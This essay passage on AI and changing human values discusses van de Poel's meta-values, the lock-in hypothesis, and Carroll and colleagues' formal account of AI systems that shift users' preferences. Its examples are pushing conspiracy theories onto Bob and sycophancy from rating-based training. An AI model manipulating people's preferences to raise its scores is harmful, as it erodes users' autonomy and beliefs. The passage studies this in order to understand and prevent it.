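Van de Poel lists four verdicts that one can reach on a change in people's values:

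- **Moral progress:** Their values have moved closer to what is morally valuable.
- **Moral regress:** Their values have moved further away from it.
- **Morally neutral change:** The change makes no moral difference.
- **Moral uncertainty:** We can't yet tell, perhaps because the technology has created situations of which nobody has enough experience.

The right response depends on the verdict. Progress is a reason to redesign a system that still follows the old values, and regress is a reason to keep protections that people have stopped asking for. After a neutral change, cost and convenience can decide. Under uncertainty it makes sense to avoid steps that would be hard to undo. Van de Poel leaves open who has the right to give the verdict, and whether there can be moral experts or the public should always take part. (Realists can explain most easily what "closer to what is morally valuable"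 means, but other views also allow for better and worse reasons.)

The verdicts depend on the difference between social acceptance and moral acceptability. People socially accept a technology if it fits their values, or if they use it without resisting it. It is morally acceptable if they have good enough moral reasons to allow it. People could therefore accept the monitoring software even if it is morally unacceptable, and neighbours could campaign against a wind farm that is morally acceptable.

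Acceptance still counts as evidence, since people who live with a system usually know things about it that its designers don't. This evidence is weakest when a system affects people who can't be asked. Taebi, in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers who look only at acceptance may overlook risks that cross borders or fall on later generations. A town might accept a nuclear waste store in return for jobs and a new swimming pool, but the people living there in a thousand years will have had no say and will get none of those benefits.

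### AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

An AI system built to satisfy a person's preferences can also influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. Developers normally train an AI system to maximise a total score, Σ R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), where *R* is the score for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s′*. This assumes that the person's scoring stays the same. The paper replaces *R* with *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's state of mind, and allows the system's actions to change θ. Someone then has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

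In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would score that at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score it at +100. If showing him nothing scores zero, the totals over three rounds are as follows:

| Whose scores count | Show him conspiracies every time | Show him none | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show them |
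| Bob's at the end | 3 × 100 = 300 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob's at the start | 3 × −100 = −300 | 0 | Show none |

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings can resemble the second row, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. The researchers see sycophancy as a possible result.

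Serving a person's initial preferences, as in the third row, also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him back if he ever stops believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving initial preferences can also change a person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

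Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as satisfied, by its own standards, as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every action. Each of the other seven can either lead to unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob to trust. Suppose the system offers him running sessions instead of conspiracies, and he hates the first one but comes to love running. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would welcome this influence. The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory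 of which preferences count when preferences change. They suggest the model could be extended to a society whose collective preferences change.

Some researchers question whether AI systems should target preferences. Gabriel warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that systems that learn from people's choices may learn from preferences people formed by adapting to discrimination. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally against treating preferences as the basic source of human values.

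In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) still consider preferences but focus on how they develop. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity, and lasting values. They argue that an AI system should influence these only in ways that keep them coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation, and that leave the person more capable. Bob may want another conspiracy video tonight but also want to be someone who checks his facts, and a system that took the second wish seriously would treat him differently. This is better than asking only what he wants now. But a committed conspiracy theorist may think he is the one checking the facts, so somebody still has to judge what counts as evidence and manipulation.

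### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots might have a similar effect on whole populations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them, and that the models then learn the same beliefs again from those users. Eventually everyone may hold the same beliefs, including false ones, too firmly for new evidence to change them.

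In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps receiving honest but imprecise evidence about it. The users tell the system what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports back. They treat its report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice. How much this matters depends on the number of users, on how far the system trusts each user (λ₁), and on how far each user trusts the system (λ₂). Every time old evidence goes round the loop, its weight is multiplied by:

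number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

The tipping point is a result of 1, which 100 users reach when both levels of trust are 0.1. If both levels are 0.05, the result is 0.25, so the echo fades and the group finds the truth. If both are 0.2, the result is 4, so the echo grows faster than new evidence comes in and the group settles on a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so large groups don't automatically cross the tipping point.

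They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on a controversial subject, taken from an internet forum. Another copy of the model played an authority that summarised the group's opinions and reported back. On all four subjects they tried, opinions converged near one extreme. One would expect this of simulated people who repeatedly consult the same authority and never see new evidence, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

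The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and older ChatGPT models, held through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the hypothesis. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated less variety after a switch, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

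Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The measure also doesn't fully match the hypothesis, because the range of ideas in people's messages can narrow without the range of their opinions narrowing. Two people who both write about immigration may disagree completely about it. A better test would randomly assign people a chatbot that was or wasn't trained on recent conversations and compare their opinions a year later.

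### Values for changing a system

Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, proposes protecting people's ability to correct AI systems as they evolve. This requires what he calls meta-values, and he suggests reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. They apply to how a system changes rather than to its individual decisions. Transparency as a meta-value means that people can find out how and why a court's AI system has changed its way of ruling since last year, whereas ordinary transparency might mean that the system can explain a ruling. To make changes reversible, the system could store earlier versions of itself that people can restore. Van de Poel wants designers to build in meta-values as fixed constraints, so that a system can't lose them as it learns.

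He prefers this to machine ethics, which aims to give machines moral reasoning so that they keep their own development within bounds. One of his reasons is that artificial moral intelligence was still very far off. This reason has lost some force, since language models have become much better at discussing moral problems. His other reason, which has lasted better, is that even an excellent moral reasoner would not know every relevant fact, and some consequences depend on choices that other people have yet to make. Adding moral reasoning also makes a system more complex, which may produce more surprises.

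Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off his list of meta-values because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more likely to change. The meta-values he lists are more stable than most values, but they can still change. Suppose a search system deletes an old story about a woman at her request, but a stored version of the system still contains it. Reversibility is a reason to keep that version, while the right to be forgotten is a reason to destroy it. If the designers made the storage permanent twenty years earlier, nobody can now choose to destroy that version for her.

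Meta-values don't remove the circularity either. Van de Poel asks only that people be able to reverse a system's evolution, not all of its consequences. A company can restore the recommender that Bob used three years ago, but it can't undo how he has changed since, and he may now see no reason to restore it. Meta-values can still keep the choice available for anyone who later has doubts.

### Three policies

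The simplest policy is to change a system whenever the values of the people who live with it change. The best argument for it is that these people bear the consequences, and anyone who overrules them has to claim to know better, as doctors and politicians did when they kept the pill from unmarried women. The main problem is that anyone who can change people's values gains influence over the system. A company, for example, could make its product acceptable by wearing down its critics.

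It is also hard to tell what people's current values are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. A hospital that updated its software after every such shift would be responding partly to people's tiredness, not just to changes in their values.

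A second policy keeps some values fixed even if people's views change. This protects people who might be persuaded to give up their own protections, and those who can't speak up, such as animals and future generations. But it also preserves the mistakes of whoever chose the values. If Dutch legislators had permanently fixed the sexual morality of 1955, the law might still not recognise rape within marriage. The policy is therefore safest when it fixes only a few values and leaves people free to change most other things.

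Or an accountable public process could decide, such as a parliamentary committee or a citizens' panel whose decisions others can challenge. Its great advantage is that participants have to give reasons. They can also ask why opinion shifted and who gained from it, and they can change their minds later. The main drawback is that a fair procedure can still reach a bad decision, since the participants' values may have adapted like everyone else's. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects that turned wastewater into drinking water, concludes that even an ideal public participation strategy is not enough to ensure that a technology is ethically acceptable. Public processes are also slow and always leave out some of the people affected.

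The third policy seems best for systems with serious effects, provided that it borrows from the other two. The process should have to consider current values as evidence, and a few fixed protections should limit what it can decide. A change in values is then a reason to review a system, but not necessarily to change it. The reviewers should be most suspicious when the change in values benefits whoever caused it. The company has no obvious reason to make employees object to the monitoring software, but if they stop objecting, it may have caused the change, so it should have to show what changed their minds.
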